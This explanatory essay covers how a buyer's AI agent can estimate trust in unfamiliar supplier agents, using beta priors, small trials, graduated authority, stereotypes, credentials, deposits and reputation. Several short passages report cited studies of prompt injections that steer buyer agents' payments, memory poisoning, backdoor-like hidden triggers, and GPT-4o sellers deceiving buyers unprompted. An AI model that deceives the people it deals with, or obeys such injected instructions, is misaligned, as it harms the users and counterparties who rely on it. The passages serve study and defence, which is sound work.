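which is positive as long as the estimate is above 0.8. Each success adds 0.2 to the margin and each failure subtracts 0.8. Multiplied by 50, these changes are +10 and −40, which are exactly the buyer's gain and loss. So when the estimate drops below 0.8, the buyer has lost 50 times the starting margin, plus at most another 40. The starting margin is 1 for Beta(9,1) and 10 for Beta(90,10). Whatever the order of the outcomes, the net loss is therefore between 50 and 90 with the weaker prior, and between 500 and 540 with the stronger one. A mediocre supplier simply takes longer to cause it.

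An optimistic prior thus works like a credit limit that the buyer grants to every stranger. (A supplier that can return under a new name gets a fresh limit each time.)

In return for the higher limit, the buyer is less likely to drop a good supplier after some bad luck. A supplier that succeeds 90% of the time has a 12% chance of falling below the threshold at some point with Beta(9,1), and practically none with Beta(90,10). For a supplier that succeeds 95% of the time, the risk is only 2% even with the weaker prior, so the buyer would be accepting a much higher limit for very little extra protection.

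The right strength depends on how much suppliers differ from one another. Beta(9,1) fits a market in which 13% of suppliers have a success rate below 0.8, while Beta(90,10) fits one in which fewer than three in a thousand do. The observer can't tell from the average success rate which kind of market it is in. The average is 0.9 in a market where every supplier succeeds at 90% of its jobs, and also in one where nine suppliers in ten always succeed and the tenth always fails. A failure in the first market is bad luck and reveals nothing about the supplier, but a single failure in the second shows that the supplier always fails.

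An observer that has seen ten thousand jobs in the divided market knows the average failure rate very precisely, but that doesn't justify a strong prior about the next supplier. The observer needs to check whether the failures are spread evenly across suppliers or come from a few of them.

### Why refusing teaches the observer nothing

Suppose the buyer's agent starts every stranger at 0.5 and has only full-size jobs to offer. It never delegates to a stranger, so it never sees an outcome that could correct the 0.5. A stranger that succeeds 95% of the time would have earned the buyer 7.5 per job on average, or 750 over a hundred jobs. The agent's records contain neither these missed earnings nor any botched files, so the agent may look well calibrated to anyone who reads them.

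Trusting strangers too much at first is easier to correct than trusting them too little, because the agent delegates jobs to them and lowers its estimate when some go wrong. An agent that trusts too little to delegate gets no such evidence. This is the best argument for starting with somewhat more trust than caution alone would suggest, especially if the buyer expects to use a good supplier many times.

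The argument works only if the observer sees the outcomes. Suppose a supplier succeeds 70% of the time, but the buyer's agent notices only half of the failures and counts the rest as successes. The supplier then appears to succeed 85% of the time, so the estimate settles above the threshold while the buyer loses 5 per job on average. The argument also fails if the first failure would bankrupt the buyer, because there would be no later jobs on which to apply what it learned.

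Refusing strangers also distorts an agent's estimate of the population average. An agent that deals only with strangers it finds promising will learn how those strangers perform, but not whether the others deserved to be turned away. It could find out by occasionally hiring a supplier it would normally refuse, starting with a small job to limit the possible loss.

### Small trials

Suppose the buyer's agent can offer files at a tenth of the usual stakes, so that a good job earns 1 and a botched one loses 4. The ratio of loss to gain hasn't changed, so the threshold is still 0.8. If the agent estimates the chance of a good job at 0.5, the first trial loses 1.5 on average. The agent has to accept this loss in exchange for information about the stranger.

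Say the agent drops the supplier at the first failure and promotes it to full-size jobs after four successes, when the estimate is 5/6, or 0.833. If all success rates really are equally likely, the expected cost of the trials is as follows:

| Trial | Chance that it takes place | Estimate beforehand | Average result if it takes place | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | −1.50 | −1.50 |
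| 2 | 1/2 | 0.667 | −0.67 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.750 | −0.25 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 0.800 | 0 | 0 |

The total is a loss of about 1.9 per stranger. One stranger in five passes, and each full-size job then earns 50 × 0.833 − 40, or 1.67, on average. The trials therefore pay for themselves if the buyer has at least six full-size jobs for each supplier that passes. If the agent ran the same test with full-size jobs, it would lose about 19 per stranger and would need 58 later jobs to recover the cost. (Both numbers are a little too high, because the agent can still drop a supplier that does badly later.)

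The trials work out very differently for different strangers:

| True success rate | Average result of the trials | Chance of passing | Average result of each later full-size job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | +2.8 | 81% | +7.5 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 41% | 0 |
| 0.70 | −1.3 | 24% | −5 |
| 0.50 | −2.8 | 6% | −15 |

With a supplier that succeeds 95% of the time, the trials make a small profit on average. If the supplier passes, twenty full-size jobs bring in another 150. The test rejects about one such supplier in five, but a more patient agent could offer further trials after a failure. Bad suppliers sometimes pass, but the margin after four successes is only 0.2, so the buyer will have lost at most 50 on full-size jobs by the time the estimate falls below 0.8.

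These calculations assume that a supplier is as likely to succeed at a large job as at a small one. Large files may be harder to clean, and success in the trials is little evidence of honesty, as with the forty small jobs earlier.

### Widening authority step by step

Instead of shrinking the whole job, the buyer can keep the gain at 10 and limit only the loss. For example, it can let the supplier work on a copy of the records and inspect the result before replacing the originals. Coleman's rule then gives the largest loss that the buyer's agent can risk at a given estimate. The possible loss has to stay below *G* × *p*/(1 − *p*), which under the beta rule equals

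*G* × (*r* + 1) / (*s* + 1).

With a gain of 10, the buyer can give a stranger jobs with a possible loss of less than 10. This limit rises to 20 after one success and to 50 after four, which is enough for the full job with its possible loss of 40. If the fifth job fails, the limit falls to 25. The expected profit is positive at every step, so the buyer doesn't have to pay for information as it did with the trials, though it does have to pay for the safeguards.

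Letting an agent's permissions grow with its record in this way is called *graduated authority*. In the framework of Tomašev and colleagues, a delegating agent can vary more than the size of the possible loss. It can prescribe every step or let the supplier choose its own sub-tasks, and it can monitor the work continuously, at intervals, or only when an event triggers a check. They add that tasks requiring little background information suit less trusted agents, because the delegating agent reveals less. They argue that the amount of oversight should change with the circumstances, since no fixed arrangement suits every task.

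The buyer's agent might first give the supplier a file of public business addresses and watch each change as the supplier makes it. After a few good jobs, it could hand over a copy of some customer records, and later give the supplier access to the live database and check the work weekly.

Graduated authority is weak against strategic suppliers too, because each success increases what they could gain by cheating. The buyer's agent therefore needs a separate limit, above which it requires escrow or a check no matter how good the supplier's record is.

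### How language models treat strangers

A language-model agent might not follow any of these rules unless its operator builds them in. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how such models behave with new partners and which arrangements help them cooperate.

They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without, which they counted as six models. Each model had instructions to maximize its own points. The models played four games:

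- The **prisoner's dilemma** had the usual two choices.
- In the **public goods game**, three players decided whether to pay into a common pool, which grew by half before all three shared it equally.
- In the **traveler's dilemma**, two sellers each named a price from 2 to 5. The lower price counted for both, and the seller who had undercut the other gained 2 at the other's expense.
- In the **trust game**, one player decided whether to entrust more money to the other, who decided at the same time whether to share the returns.

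Tewolde and colleagues ran each game once without any mechanism and then with four kinds. Under *repetition*, the same players kept meeting. Under *reputation*, each player got a random new partner every round and saw what that partner had done in the last three rounds. A fuller version of reputation also showed what the partner's earlier partners had done. Under both repetition and reputation, players were told there was an 80% chance of another round. Under *mediation*, players could hand their move to a mediator whose plan they all knew. Under *contracts*, they could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did. The models proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

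#### Two defaults that sustain themselves

Tewolde and colleagues prove that self-interested players can sustain full cooperation under all four mechanisms. For reputation, their main proof uses the standing rule and counts every player as good at the start, so everyone cooperates with strangers. The proof requires that further rounds be likely enough and that players know about their partners' earlier partners.

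But universal defection is also stable. If everyone else refuses to cooperate with strangers, an agent that cooperates with them only loses. The best starting level of trust therefore depends on the level other agents use, and game theory alone doesn't settle whether a population will begin with trust.

#### Results

In the following table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The averages come from Tewolde and colleagues, and the figures for each game are their average payoffs converted to the same scale.

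| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
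| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, almost all the models defected almost all the time. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest, which cooperated about half the time in most games. Unconditional trust was a poor default among these models, since GPT-4o scored −0.13 on average, worse than if everyone had defected, while the others scored between 0.09 and 0.14.

Reputation had the weakest average effect of the four mechanisms, but its effect varied widely between games. It didn't help in the traveler's dilemma but helped quite a lot in the trust game, which is the closest of the four games to the buyer's position.

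The models cooperated less with the fuller version, even though it should have helped them tell a justified refusal from a selfish one. The gap between the two average scores is smaller than the reported uncertainty in either, but it is in the same direction in all four games. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the extra history, or the way the prompt presented it, may have done more harm than good.

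Mediation and contracts have an advantage with strangers because a player can rely on the arrangement instead of having to judge its partner. A well-designed mediator cooperates on a player's behalf only if everyone else has also delegated to it. A well-designed contract pays players for cooperating and takes effect only if all of them accept. Mediation requires a mediator that keeps to its plan, and contracts require a way to enforce payments, but strangers may lack either. The gains from contracts were also uneven. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than mutual cooperation would have given it, while GPT-4o scored 0.45.

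Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which more successful models gradually replaced less successful ones. Scores rose to 0.99 or higher under repetition, mediation and contracts. The method wasn't suitable for reputation, so it is unclear whether the same selection would make cooperation with new partners more common.

#### The first round

In the first round of the games with reputation, no player has a record, so the models' choices roughly show their default trust. In the trust game, they hesitated only slightly to cooperate. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, all the models except the two Geminis defected between 50% and 100% of the time. The default therefore varied with both the model and the game. A buyer's agent running on one of these models might start strangers at quite different levels of trust depending on how its task is described.

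In the reputation games, Tewolde and colleagues found that the models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. More surprisingly, the models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. If this is a real preference for strangers, a good record would be worse than none, and suppliers would have reason to discard their names even after honest work.

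The comparison doesn't establish such a preference. The players all started together and got new partners every round, so apparently only first-round partners lacked a history. A model that met a partner that had just cooperated had already played at least one round. It may have lost points to someone else and become less cooperative towards everyone. The partner's record may also have contained defections from earlier rounds.

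Other results suggest that the models didn't reason carefully about the value of a good reputation. In the prisoner's dilemma, players who saw only their partner's record cooperated more when another round was less likely, although a shorter future should have made a reputation less valuable. The score was 0.32 when the chance of another round was 90%, 0.41 at 80% and 0.54 at 70%. Tewolde and colleagues also had GPT-5.2, one of the six models in the games, classify the players' written reasoning. It found uncertainty about what others intended or would do in 58% of the reasoning from the reputation games, but no mention of repaying good or bad conduct in kind.

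An experimenter could test whether models favour strangers by adding new players midway through the game, so that the same model meets partners with and without a record in the same round.

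## Using indirect signs when there is no record

Small trials cost the buyer's agent about 1.9 per stranger, so it would help to know which strangers are worth trying. A supplier without a record still has visible features, such as the company behind it and the model it runs on. The buyer's agent may already know how other suppliers with those features performed.

### Learning from similar agents

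In bootstrapping methods, an observer uses what it knows about familiar agents to form a starting estimate for a stranger. Burnett, Norman and Sycara first proposed a method of this kind in 2010 and developed it in *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems* (2013). The observer fits a statistical model to all the agents it knows, to predict an agent's success rate from its visible features. When a stranger arrives, the observer enters the stranger's features and uses the prediction as a *base rate*, *a*.

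Suppose specialist data cleaners have done 200 jobs for the buyer's agent, 160 of them well, while general-purpose suppliers have done 300, 165 of them well. A new specialist then gets a base rate of 0.8 and a new generalist gets 0.55. As outcomes come in, the estimate becomes

*p* = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2) + *a* × 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2).

This is the beta rule with a different starting point. The observer still imagines two earlier jobs, but assumes that a share *a* of them went well, rather than half.

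| Good jobs | Bad jobs | Estimate for a specialist (*a* = 0.8) | Estimate for a generalist (*a* = 0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 78 | 20 | 0.796 | 0.791 |

The specialist needs one good job to get above the threshold of 0.8, and the generalist needs three. After two successes and six failures, the specialist's estimate is 0.2 + 0.16, or 0.36, and its favourable start no longer helps much. After 98 jobs, the two starting points give almost the same estimate.

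Giving the base rate the weight of two imagined jobs is only a convention. As with any prior, it should get more weight the more alike the specialists are.

Burnett and colleagues found that stereotypes could complement existing trust models and give observers more confidence in their estimates when both direct evidence and reports were scarce. Taylor and colleagues consider stereotypes most useful where agents come and go so quickly that few build up a record. They also describe a method by Fang and colleagues for handling features the observer has not seen before. An observer that has dealt with agents in China but none in Japan can judge an agent in Japan by what it knows about agents in Asia. A buyer's agent could do the same with a new version of a familiar language model, though information about a broader group is usually less useful for predicting how any one member will behave.

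### What each sign can establish

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compared the grounds for trust that different agent protocols rely on, including endorsements, self-descriptions, proofs and deposits. They concluded that none is enough by itself. The main signs available to the buyer's agent have different gaps:

| Sign | What a check can establish | What it leaves open | Who can fake it |
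|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Who answers for the agent | How the agent will act | A shell company, or a thief with the operator's keys |
| Underlying model | Roughly what the agent is capable of | Its instructions, tools and memory | An operator that names a better model than it uses |
| Role | What agents in that position usually do | Whether this one does it | Anyone, unless an organization assigns the role |
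| Self-written description | What the agent claims | Whether the claim is true | The agent or its operator |
| Certificate | That an issuer vouched for something on some date | Conduct since then, or on other tasks | A careless or dishonest issuer |
| Deposit | That the agent has money to lose | Whether anyone will detect bad work | Hardly anyone, but a rich cheat can afford it |
| Cryptographic proof | That a precise statement holds for certain data | Whether the data are true and the statement matters | Whoever controls the source of the data |

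#### Operator and model

A *know-your-agent* check resembles the identity checks banks make on new customers. According to Biometric Update's *KYA emerges as essential tool to ensure agentic AI is trustworthy* (2026), the check establishes an agent's identity attributes, authorizations and permissions. The buyer's agent might learn that a certain company runs the supplier and has authorized it to sign contracts, but not whether the supplier cleans records well.

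*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) draws the same distinction for two common technologies. Decentralized identifiers, which an agent can create without a central registry, establish identity but not reputation for conduct. Similarly, the certificates that secure websites authenticate a domain but not the conduct of whoever runs it. IETF's *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), a draft internet specification, therefore has separate entries for identity and behaviour. If only an agent's organization vouches for its identity, the specification labels the agent accordingly, even if its behaviour score is high.

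Knowing the operator can still help a lot with deterrence, which Gatta and colleagues showed is weaker when new identities are easy to create. The supplier in the earlier example could take 60 by cheating but would earn only 33 from honest work. If its operator runs four more suppliers, each expecting ten jobs at a profit of 3 each, and buyers would drop all five after a betrayal, honesty is worth 153 to the operator. Cheating no longer pays, provided that buyers can trace all five suppliers to the operator and the operator can't just register another company.

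An honest operator can also lose control of its agent. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in text that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. Hu and Rong point out that this can make even an agent with a good reputation behave in ways it normally wouldn't. The agent would still pass an identity check.

The underlying model can be a useful feature for the stereotype method, since the games run by Tewolde and colleagues showed that models differ. But the buyer's agent often has only the operator's word about which model a supplier uses. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes watermarks that would let an agent prove what model it runs without revealing proprietary details. This wouldn't show whether the operator had told the model to do the job quickly and skip the difficult rows.

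#### Roles and chosen references

FIRE, a trust model that Huynh and colleagues published in 2004, lets a designer give an agent rules about what to expect from others based on their roles. For example, a buyer might have a rule that suppliers from its own company usually deliver good work. The agent can then make a starting estimate without any examples to learn from, but the accuracy of that estimate depends on the designer's knowledge.

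FIRE can also use *certified reputation*, which consists of references from earlier partners that the target selects. The observer doesn't have to search for witnesses, but the target will choose its best references.

Suppose a supplier presents five good references. If it had done only five jobs, they would be strong evidence, because a supplier with a success rate of 0.95 succeeds at all five 77% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.6 only 8% of the time. But if the supplier chose them from ten jobs, the better supplier would almost always have five good references to show, and the worse one would have them 83% of the time, so the references would hardly distinguish the two. The buyer's agent needs to know how many jobs the supplier has done, or to choose the references itself.

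#### Certificates

A certificate replaces the supplier's own claims with an issuer's. Hu and Rong observe that a language model can invent a qualification but can't produce someone else's valid signature. The observer still has to trust the issuer and check that the certificate belongs to this agent and that the issuer hasn't withdrawn it. Hu and Rong recommend using certificates that expire quickly and come from a variety of issuers.

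Tomašev and colleagues envisage signed credentials for specific capabilities, so that a supplier certified to clean records gains no credit as a negotiator. *The Agent Economy* adds signed records of misconduct. An agent has no reason to present such a record about itself, so these records help only if the observer can look them up and the agent hasn't changed its name.

#### Deposits

A deposit can deter cheating and also discourage incompetent suppliers from applying. Suppose a supplier makes a profit of 3 on every job but forfeits 15 whenever it botches one. It breaks even at a success rate of 0.8, so a worse supplier that knows its own rate will stay away. But if only one botched job in three is detected, a supplier with a success rate of 0.4 can break even.

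Who receives the money also matters. If the buyer gets the 15, a botched job costs them 25 instead of 40, and the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.71. But the buyer could then profit by reporting a failure that never happened, so someone neutral has to judge the work.

Deposits exclude honest newcomers that have no money. *The Agent Economy* suggests that agents could pledge their reputation as collateral instead, which helps established agents but not new ones.

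#### Proofs

CCTI, the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure, describes a case like that of the buyer's agent. A manufacturer's agent is looking for a new supplier. A supplier's agent claims that the supplier meets the specification, has a low carbon footprint and is financially stable, but the records behind these claims are confidential. CCTI wants to tie such records to their sources and then use cryptographic proofs to confirm the claims without disclosing the records. It hypothesizes that this will let agents reach agreements they otherwise couldn't.

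A proof could show the buyer's agent that 500 of the supplier's past files passed a particular test. Unless the proof covered every past file, the supplier could have left out its failures. The proof also wouldn't show that the test would catch the errors that matter to this buyer.

Proofs can take a lot of computation, so Ethereum's *ERC-8004* matches the strength of the check to the value at risk. Feedback from earlier clients may be enough for ordering a pizza. For a medical diagnosis, the client might require a cryptographic proof of the computation, an attestation from secure hardware, or a repeat of the work by parties that stand to lose a deposit. Hu and Rong also favour proofs and deposits for high-impact actions, and would use certificates mainly to identify and find agents. The buyer's agent would therefore check little when it keeps a backup, but much more when the records go into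 a tax filing.

### A market full of false claims

Many protocols begin with agents' descriptions of themselves. In Google's A2A protocol, for example, an agent publishes an *AgentCard* listing its skills. Hu and Rong would use such descriptions to select candidates for further checks, not to make important decisions. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models are that cautious.

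The simulated markets were for Mexican restaurants and for contractors, with either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer had a language-model agent that searched for businesses, asked them questions, received offers and paid. A purchase counted as satisfactory only if it included everything the customer required.

In one set of tests, some businesses put false claims in their descriptions, such as invented awards, quotes from fictitious customers, or warnings of food poisoning at competitors. Others used prompt injections, including a fake emergency notice telling agents not to contact competitors. Bansal and colleagues measured the average number of payments, out of a possible three, that went to the manipulative businesses.

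Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually made less than one payment to these businesses, although the stronger prompt injection raised Gemini's figure to 1.6 in the restaurant market. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were much more vulnerable, and after prompt injections they often sent all their payments to these businesses. Invented awards and reviews also worked on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

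All the awards in the test were fake, so the results don't show that the resistant models can recognize a genuine credential. A model that ignored awards altogether would have done just as well. A useful test would mix real certificates with false ones and give the agents a way to check them.

Even the models that resisted false claims didn't choose carefully between offers. When several businesses made offers, every model strongly favoured the first to arrive, choosing it 60 to 100% of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some conditions. When the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

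A supplier facing such a buyer gains more from answering quickly than from earning a certificate. The buyer's operator could prevent this with ordinary code that holds back all offers until a deadline. The agents in these markets didn't learn from past purchases, so the experiment can't show how soon they would have corrected their mistakes after bad outcomes.

### When one copy's record counts for another

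An operator can start a hundred copies of a successful supplier in minutes. If the copies share a model, instructions, tools and memory, the record of one is good evidence about the rest. They also share weaknesses. If one copy misreads a date format, the others probably will too, so dividing a job among five copies doesn't spread the buyer's risk.

Copies with different instructions or memories are harder to judge. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents received either the persona (a written character description) or the memory of another agent. Across twenty pairs, each change moved the recipient's behaviour about 60% of the way towards the donor's, and memory had a slightly larger effect. The choice of model also mattered. The experiment measured behaviour and the expression of personality, not reliability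 at work, so the 60% figure is little help in deciding how much of one copy's record should carry over to another. But the result suggests that the same model can behave quite differently after different experiences.

An agent's record is better evidence about a copy of it for some traits than for others. A supplier's skill at spotting duplicate entries may come mainly from its model, in which case a copy with new instructions will probably have it too. A clean record on confidentiality is weaker evidence, because the first agent may have had less opportunity to leak anything, for example if it had no internet access and the copy does.

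The buyer's agent can count each of the first copy's jobs at a reduced weight, as it can with small jobs when considering a large one. It can estimate the weight from suppliers it already knows. If pairs of suppliers with the same model but different instructions have success rates no more alike than those of random pairs, the weight should be close to zero.

### Blaming every agent for one

The opposite mistake is to hold one agent's conduct against agents that have little in common with it. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) tested whether people do this. In one experiment, 684 participants read about an assistant called Ezal, described as either a human or an AI. Depending on the version of the story, Ezal either deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind at work or installed ordinary software by the usual procedure.

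Participants then rated how likely AIs in general were to act immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had read about the misbehaving AI gave an average of 3.61, compared with 2.51 among those who had read about the harmless one. When Ezal was human, ratings of humans in general hardly differed, at 4.15 and 4.05. (People still thought worse of humans than of AIs, even after reading about the malicious AI.)

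An earlier experiment by Manoli and colleagues, which used narrower groups, found no such double standard. One bad chatbot assistant damaged the standing of chatbot assistants about as much as one bad human assistant damaged that of human assistants. They suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans are, but didn't test that explanation. The participants were also reacting to a short story and had nothing at stake.

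Some generalization is reasonable, because one stranger's failure is evidence about other strangers. But a single failure should only slightly change an experienced observer's estimate of strangers. If 43 of the buyer's first 50 trials of unknown suppliers went well, one more failure lowers the success rate from 0.86 to 0.84. A larger change would need a specific reason, such as a defect in a model that many suppliers share.

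### Signs that stop working

A feature can be correlated with good conduct without causing it, and the correlation may not last. Suppose half of all suppliers always succeed and half always fail. If 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones publish a privacy policy, a supplier with a policy has a 0.82 probability of success. Buyers start to prefer suppliers with a policy, so bad suppliers copy one. Once 80% of the bad suppliers have a policy, the probability falls to 0.53. A feature stays informative only if it is harder or more expensive for bad suppliers to acquire than for good ones, such as a deposit that bad suppliers would often forfeit.

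Even an accurate sign of a target's character may matter less than the target's incentives. In *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?*, Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024) distinguish hidden qualities, such as ability and integrity, from the visible behaviour that is a sign of them. They had 54 people collect products in a simulated supermarket alongside artificial agents. The visible cues had some influence on trustworthiness, but the players' strategies and how they weighed costs and benefits mattered more. A careful supplier may likewise skimp on an order that pays too little.

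### Good newcomers from bad groups

A general-purpose supplier that succeeds 95% of the time still starts at 0.55, so it never gets a first full-size job from the buyer's agent. Other buyers won't help if they have learned the same stereotype. Burnett and colleagues let observers share their stereotypes, which spreads useful experience but can also spread mistakes. They show that stereotypes can also help an observer detect unwanted biases in the opinions it receives.

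Bias can also change how its targets behave. Şensoy (2014) modelled a biased player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that the bias could give others a reason to defect. For example, a generalist supplier has little to gain from working carefully if it expects buyers to distrust generalists regardless. If it then works carelessly, its failures go into the buyers' records and make the low base rate look accurate.

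The buyer's agent therefore can't tell from accurate predictions alone whether its stereotype is fair. It could offer some generalists small trial jobs and tell them that good work will lead to larger ones. If their success rate then rises, at least part of the original difference came from how buyers had treated them.

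## Checking that the record still belongs to the agent

Suppose one supplier has done 42 jobs for the buyer's agent, 40 of them well, so the beta rule scores it at 41/44, or 0.93. Its operator then replaces the language model behind it with a cheaper one but keeps the name. Another supplier has botched nine of its ten jobs, which gives it a score of 0.17. Its operator closes the account and opens a new one, so the buyer's agent treats it as a newcomer and starts it at 0.6. The buyer's agent has counted correctly, but 0.93 may be far too high for the first supplier, and 0.6 is almost certainly too high for the second.

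### The argument that agents can't carry a reputation

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that problems like these make reputation useless for language-model agents. Their argument has four steps:

1. Reputation keeps someone trustworthy only if eight conditions hold.
2. Humans roughly meet the conditions because each has a single body, which lasts, can suffer and is impossible to copy cheaply.
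3. Language-model agents have four properties that undermine all eight conditions.
4. Reputation is therefore "structurally inapplicable" to these agents.

Hu and colleagues describe reputation as a loop. Observers combine what they have seen of an agent into a reputation and use it to decide how much work to give the agent. Gaining or losing work then gives the agent a reason to behave well, and its new conduct enters the record. The conditions for this, and the properties that undermine them, are as follows:

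| Condition | What it requires | What undermines it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The same party stays behind the name | Swappable parts, free copying |
| Costly identity | A new name is expensive | Swappable parts, free copying |
| Continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Swappable parts, changeable persona |
| Repetition | The same party keeps coming back | Swappable parts, changeable persona |
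| Observability | Others see the conduct or get reliable reports | Swappable parts, changeable persona |
| Memory | The party and its community remember what happened | Detachable memory, free copying |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | Losing a reputation hurts | Detachable memory, free copying |
| Social learning | Others see the punishment and adjust | Detachable memory, free copying |

An agent's *swappable parts* are its model, instructions, tools, memory and controlling code, any of which an operator can replace without changing the agent's name. Hu and colleagues complain that existing schemes identify only the container for these parts. ERC-8004, for example, ties a record to a wallet address, whatever software uses the wallet. Hu and colleagues also object to other researchers' comparison of agent identifiers to aircraft tail numbers, because an airframe is physically stable and modifying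 one requires a new certificate and leaves traces, while an operator can change an agent silently.

A model's *persona* is the character it plays. Hu and colleagues cite research in which assigning a persona made a model's output up to six times as toxic. Personas can also drift unintentionally during long conversations.

*Detachable memory* means that a bad rating doesn't change the model, whose weights stay fixed during use. The agent can take the rating into account only if the rating is in its instructions or external memory, and the operator can delete it from either. Outsiders can tamper with the memory too. One attack that Hu and colleagues cite planted false memories using only ordinary queries, with a success rate of 98.2%.

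Because of *free copying*, an operator can delete a badly rated agent and start an identical one within seconds. Someone can also make a modified imitation of a well-rated agent and profit from the resemblance.

The title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has several distinct personality states with gaps in memory between them. Courts have never settled whether to hold each personality responsible, treat the personalities as symptoms, or hold the body responsible. Hu and colleagues think agents are a harder case because agents don't even have a shared body.

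Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation would fail and also do harm. An agent could build a good record in hours by doing thousands of tiny jobs, then exploit it in one large job. Users would entrust too much to highly rated agents, and operators could blame the score when something went wrong. Hu and colleagues would rather constrain agents in advance, monitor them continuously and stop them automatically when they deviate.

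#### Their replies to objections

Companies, like artificial agents, have no bodies, but they have reputations. Hu and colleagues argue that a company's reputation works through people, because shareholders lose money, executives face prosecution and employees lose their jobs. Online marketplaces rate goods successfully, but goods don't change after they leave the factory, and their makers are liable for defects.

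Hu and colleagues also argue that better models will not remove the problem. Training can stabilize the persona of one configuration, but the operator can still replace or copy that configuration. Models that learned continually would remember punishments better, but their behaviour would also keep changing. People change too, but nobody can copy a person, reset them to an earlier state, or replace them with someone else who has the same face.

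### Informing without deterring

The argument is weakest at its first step. The full loop may need all eight conditions, but observers can learn from a record even if it deters no one. For them to learn from it, the record has to refer to something that persists, behaves consistently and can be observed, and they have to remember what they saw. The agent being judged doesn't need to remember anything or care about losing its reputation.

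Hu and colleagues cite fixed weights to show that an agent can't learn from punishment, but fixed weights also help with predicting what it will do, because past jobs don't change the model. If the instructions, tools and memory stay the same too, each job of a given kind has roughly the same chance of success. The beta rule assumes this, and the assumption may suit such an agent better than it suits a person.

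Hu and colleagues partly concede the point. They call reputation "impossible" as a basis for expectations about an agent's inner commitments, but only "degraded" as a basis for predicting its behaviour. A degraded estimate can still be useful to the buyer's agent, which only needs to tell whether *p* is above 0.8.

Their stronger objection is that even a fixed configuration may behave differently when the stakes or circumstances change. They cite experiments in which models behaved well until a particular trigger appeared, and safety training did not remove this hidden behaviour. A record of the model's ordinary jobs would never reveal the trigger. This possibility limits how far the buyer's agent can extend a record to unfamiliar jobs, much as the forty small jobs were little evidence about the job with 60 at stake. It is a weaker reason to ignore the record when the job is of a familiar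 kind.

#### Deterrence without suffering

The claim that language-model agents can't be deterred is also too strong. In the reputation games described earlier, a strategic supplier stays honest because it expects to lose future income, which requires neither pain nor a memory of past punishment. An agent told that buyers will see its rating can take that into account on every job, even if it forgets everything afterwards. The models that Tewolde and colleagues tested had fixed weights, yet they cooperated more in the trust game when partners could see their records. However, they didn't weigh future income consistently.

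Results from a market experiment are similarly mixed. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o played both sellers and buyers. Each seller secretly chose to make high- or low-quality goods, then chose which quality to advertise. Buyers saw the advertised quality, a fixed price and the seller's past ratings, and learned the true quality only after paying. When ratings were the only safeguard, sellers began deceiving buyers without being told to.

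Lei and colleagues then let sellers back a claim with a *warrant*, a deposit that a seller forfeits if a buyer successfully challenges the claim. This reduced deception. It also kept the benefits of trade higher and more stable when the experimenters put sellers under financial pressure. The sellers had no bodies and couldn't suffer, but they still responded to a penalty that they could foresee. Ratings alone were a poor deterrent, however, which supports a more modest version of the conclusion that Hu and colleagues draw. (The experiment used only GPT-4o, which was more cooperative than newer models in the earlier games without a mechanism, so newer sellers might deceive buyers even more.)

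### Binding the record to a configuration

As one safeguard, Hu and colleagues propose *configuration binding*, which uses cryptography to tie an agent's identity to its current model, instructions, tools and memory. Any change would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. Resetting a reputation makes sense only if it meant something before the change. Their own proposal therefore implies that the informing half of reputation can still work, provided that the record belongs to a configuration instead of a name.

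*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) sets out a design for this called Binding Agent ID, which combines a cryptographic commitment to the agent's program, a digest of its configuration and the verified identity of a responsible user or institution. The digest is a short fingerprint that can cover the model's weights, the prompt template, the tool permissions and the safety policy. When the agent starts, it has to prove that the loaded code and configuration match what it registered. Updates produce new versions of the identity.

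A supplier that rents its model from another company may be unable to give such a proof, because it has no access to the weights. Hu and colleagues point out that model providers regularly change models without notice. A single named agent may also pass work to a group of sub-agents, each with its own configuration. The buyer's agent would need proofs from the model provider and the sub-agents as well.
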